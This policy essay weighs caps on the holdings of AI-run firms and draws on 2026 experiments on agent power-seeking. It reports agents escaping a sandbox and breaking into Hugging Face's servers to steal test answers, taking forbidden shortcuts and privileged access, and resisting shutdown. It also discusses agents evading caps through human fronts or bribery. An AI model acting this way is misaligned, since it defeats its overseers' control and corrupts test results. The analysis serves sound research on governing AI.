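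Growth firms could start out rare and still come to dominate. If they began with 5 percent of all resources and dividend firms with the other 95, the growth firms would hold half in year 34. That is slow enough for a government to notice and respond if someone is measuring the growth firms' share.

### Where the surplus goes

Once the growth firm reaches the cap, it earns 2 units a year that it can't keep. By year 20 these earnings total 14.7 units, more than the firm itself holds. The cap's effect depends on who gets these earnings.

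If the firm pays the surplus to human owners who spend it, the firm stops growing and people receive the income, as the cap's supporters want. If the owners save the money instead, they become very rich, much as Rockefeller did after the 1911 break-up. That may be acceptable to someone who worries only about AI agents, but less so to someone who worries about concentrated wealth of any kind.

The firm could also spend the surplus on itself without owning more. It could rent better models, advertise, or cut its prices until rivals gave up. Lower prices would benefit customers, at least while the rivals survived. It could also hire lobbyists to get the cap raised. Xu warns that agents with their own money could bribe people to get around security controls, or hire them to do things that the agents' safety filters would block. Xu suggests restricting what agents may buy, so that an agent could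 pay for computing power but not for human labour. That rule would make it hard for an agent to run a delivery firm, which needs drivers.

The cap fails if the surplus goes into new firms under the same control. In year 13 the growth firm puts its extra 0.7 units into a second firm. The second firm also earns 20 percent, and when it reaches 10 units it helps fund a third. By year 20 the group has three firms at the cap and a fourth with 8.3 units, a total of 38.3. By year 25 it has ten firms and 95.4 units. The growth firm would have reached the same totals alone without a cap.

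A control test that counted the ten firms as one would prevent this, but the agent might avoid the test by using people as fronts. Cowen and Pearson suggest that an agent able to pay someone to buy hardware could also pay someone to open an account for it. They expect any law that treats agents and people differently to be hard to enforce, because each can act on the other's behalf.

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only how far each firm can grow, and owners still have good reason to copy whatever made a firm successful. Suppose ten unrelated people notice that the growth firm pays its owner 2 units a year, and each founds a firm with a copy of its agent. A control test would rightly treat these firms as separate, yet the same kind of agent would now run eleven firms at the cap.

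### A cap on each firm or on all of them together

Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of business resources and each AI-run firm may hold 10. No such firm could hold more than 1 percent, but 60 firms at the cap would together hold 60 percent. Whether that is dangerous depends on how alike the firms are. Sixty firms with different owners, models and goals would check one another to some extent. If one model ran them all, a single flaw could affect 60 percent of the economy's business resources at once.

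A government could instead cap the total that all AI-run firms hold, for example at 300 units. An owner could not escape this limit by starting new firms, because their holdings would count toward the total. This cap also better fits the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people keep some influence over the economy and the state because both depend on human work and participation, and that this influence could fade as AI takes over the work, even if no AI system seizes power. If so, the total matters more than the size of the largest firm. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP, which would help show when such a limit was becoming necessary.

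A cap on the total needs a rule for dividing the 300 units. If the government gave them out in order of application, the first AI-run firms would shut out later ones. It could instead auction permits, each allowing a firm to hold one unit for a year. But a firm that expected to earn 20 percent on its next unit could outbid one that expected 10 percent, so the permits would go to the firms that expected the highest returns. Without a limit on each firm as well, the best-funded bidder might end up with most of the 300 units.

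A cap on the total also gives owners more reason to evade the definition of an AI-run firm. Once all 300 units were taken, an owner who wanted another AI-run warehouse would have a strong reason to install a human figurehead.

Taxes could slow the growth firm without capping its size. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and restricting which assets AI systems may own, and Xu proposes progressive taxes on agents' surplus to pay for basic public services. Taxing a quarter of the growth firm's profit, and none of the dividend firm's, would cut the growth firm's rate to 15 percent and its share after 20 years to 71 percent. A tax of half its profit would keep the two firms level. The government would also decide where the money went. But without a cap, a firm that found a way to earn 40 percent would pull ahead again.

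### Why a cap might still help

If an owner knows that her firm must stop growing at 10 units, an agent that wants to grow forever is worth less to her. She may prefer one that runs a firm of that size well and pays her reliably. Developers who sell agents to such owners would then have less reason to train them to seek endless growth. A cap could therefore influence which goals people give to agents, even though it cannot change the goals of an agent already running.

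A capped firm is also easier to replace. If an agent that controls 1 percent of a country's warehouses starts to behave strangely, the authorities can switch it off and let competitors take over its customers. If it controls 40 percent, officials may hesitate because they fear shops will run out of goods, much as the Supreme Court hesitated to halt Standard Oil's trade in 1911.

Finally, a cap gives regulators time to learn how agents behave when they manage large sums. In the example, it keeps the growth firm at 10 units in year 20 instead of 38.3, even if the cap does not last much beyond then. Regulators could raise the limit later if the agents proved trustworthy, which would be much easier than taking resources back from a firm that already had them.

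Cowen and Pearson raise the concern that if agents can hold capital, the ones that value it most and have the fewest other goals may end up with most of it. Their example of a harmless agent is one that wants only enough computing power to read Proust all day. It would never compete for a warehouse, so the agents that own warehouses would be disproportionately acquisitive. Some of these might exploit gaps in enforcement, and more law-abiding agents might then have to do the same to keep up.

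Cowen and Pearson think reputation helps hold such agents back, because most wealth comes from repeated dealings and an agent known for cheating loses partners. They think the outcome may go either way, depending on how much trust there is at the start. But a bad reputation hurts firms that cheat, and the growth firm is honest. Suppliers and customers would probably be glad to deal with it, but a cap would still stop it from growing past 10 units.

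### What a cap would cost

Suppose the cap forces the growth firm's owners to invest their surplus elsewhere, at a lower return of 10 percent. By year 20, the firm and these investments are together worth 30.3 units, compared with 38.3 without the cap. The loss of about a fifth would fall partly on people who own no shares, such as customers who wanted the firm's deliveries and workers it would have hired.

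The loss from a cap is smaller if other firms can do the same work nearly as well, and larger if size itself is useful, as in a rail network or the training of a large model. A single cap for all industries would therefore be too loose in some and much too tight in others.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that restrictions on AI's economic role would sacrifice value, and they warn that the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade the restrictions. They therefore regard such limits as "stopgaps". Without the cap, the growth firm in the example would earn about 7.7 units a year by year 20, so the cap costs it 5.7 units a year. By year 25 it costs 17.1. Evading the cap would hardly be worthwhile at first, but within a decade it would become very tempting for both the owner and the agent.

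Lobbying may be more dangerous than hidden companies, because it can remove the cap for everyone. A firm that would gain 5.7 units a year from repeal could rationally spend its whole 2-unit surplus on lobbying for it. The repeal of many state limits on bank deposits suggests that such lobbying could work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect economic power to turn into influence over the rules that govern it. A cap reduces what any one firm can spend on politics, but 60 firms at the cap would share an interest in abolishing it.

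### Would a cap make agents more dangerous?

The main safety argument for letting AIs own property also bears on how strict a cap should be. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI with long-term goals that differ from its owner's. Under present law the AI is property, and the company that owns it will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI gains nothing by obeying the law, since it expects to lose everything whether or not it does. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other before the other can act, even though both would be better off at peace.

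Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI that could earn computing power by selling medical research would have a continuing reason to keep the peace, because a war would destroy its trading partners. Courts could also punish an AI in proportion to its offence by taking property from it.

This objection is strong against the American state bills that would bar AIs from owning anything, but much weaker against a high cap, which leaves an agent with lawful work and something to lose. Salib and Goldstein themselves worry that AIs could use property to gain power, and a cap would fit among the duties they would attach to AI rights. Under those duties, an AI might have to disclose how it used its computing power, and it could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs a right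 to copy themselves freely, because many copies acting together could undo the incentives for peace.

Their example of a war over resources gives a rough idea of how low a cap could safely go. The war destroys 20 percent of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If AIs had only a one in ten chance of winning, they could expect 8 percent, so a cap could safely be lower.

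Now suppose the law caps the share held by all AIs at 30 percent. Leaving out the gains from trade, peace is better for them as long as

chance of winning × 80 percent < 30 percent

which means a chance below 37.5 percent. A cap that was safe while AIs were weak could become a reason to fight if they grew stronger, unless trade with people was worth enough to make up the difference. The example treats all AIs as one side that plans together, which may be wrong. But it suggests that a cap should come with a lawful way to raise it, and that a cap low enough to strangle ordinary business would be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about fines, which could be so heavy that AIs had no productive way to cooperate.

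The effect of a cap also depends on which resource it limits. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI better than people at every job might hire them if its scarcest resource was something people do not need. An AI short of advanced chips would rather pay a person to maintain its servers than use chips to guide a robot, but an AI short of energy might see people as competitors for it. On this reasoning, a cap on computing power could give agents more reason to employ people, while a cap on electricity might give them less.

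On one account, giving an AI rights would be a net danger if those rights let a moderately powerful AI become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. A cap on wealth blocks one way for an AI to become that strong, but it would not stop a small firm's agents from making themselves far more capable if they discovered how to do it without much money.

Other writers on AI rights do not rule out a cap either. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give each AI inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. That is a minimum, and a government could still set a cap far above it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI, because human rights conflict all the time and the law has ways of balancing them. The law could limit an AI's right to property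 on the same basis.

### Do AI agents seek more resources than they need?

Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that current agents rarely take resources they don't need, but that some will break rules when they have no permitted way to finish a job.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven leading models 2,800 routine maintenance tasks on an isolated Linux computer. They looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as an agent creating a new user account as instructed and then giving itself unrestricted access. In some runs, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. After correcting for AI judges that flagged too much, they estimated rates of power-seeking from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model. Acquiring resources was only one of the five behaviours they counted, along with others such as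 hiding actions and resisting shutdown. When they told models to seek power, they detected it every time, so the low rates were probably not due to the test missing such behaviour.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud computing budget was running out, and the agent could either cut back services and request more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut was to submit a job through a more privileged account that nobody had assigned to the agent.

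In experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took forbidden shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Telling agents that success was critical made little difference. But the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut would complete the task.

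That result is relevant to caps because an agent with an open-ended goal is in a similar position once its firm reaches the limit. It has no permitted way to grow but may have several forbidden ones. The comparison is imperfect, since a capped firm can still do its ordinary work, while the agents in the experiment could not finish theirs. Still, the result is a reason to expect more attempts at evasion at the cap than below it, and to inspect firms most closely as they approach it.

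Agents can also take drastic steps to finish a limited task. Cowen and Pearson describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment, found an internet connection and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. The agents were aiming for a perfect score, and nothing in the account suggests they were trying to build up resources for later.

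Neither set of experiments tests the selection argument very directly, because the agents had short tasks and none could keep its gains and invest them for years. The growth firm also doesn't need an agent that seeks resources unprompted. Its owner can tell it to maximise profit and reinvest everything, and an obedient agent will do so. The low rates are reassuring about theft and disobedience, but they provide little evidence about how fast a law-abiding firm would grow.

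### What would decide between the views

The most useful evidence would come from the financial accounts of real AI-run firms. If these firms reinvest a much larger share of their profits than similar firms run by people, and keep growing faster even when they are large, the case for a cap becomes much stronger. If their owners withdraw the profits and spend them, or their returns fall as rivals copy them, ordinary competition and tax law may be enough. A register of AI-run firms could collect these figures.

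Researchers could also test whether agents would evade a cap before a government relied on one. They could have agents run simulated firms over many years, cap some of the firms, and give those firms ways to cheat, such as a willing human front or an unregistered subsidiary. They could then measure whether agents with bounded goals cheated less, and whether a high cap led to less cheating than a low one. If most agents stopped at the limit and paid out the surplus, the fear that caps push activity into hidden firms would look exaggerated. If agents routinely set up hidden firms, a cap on each firm would do little until regulators could find them.

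Salib and Goldstein's claim is the hardest to test because it concerns AIs powerful enough to fight, and nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers could test a weaker version by giving one group of agents a lawful way to earn more resources, denying it to another, and comparing how often each group broke the rules. The blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices* are a first step, though they closed off a single task rather than all of an agent's future prospects.
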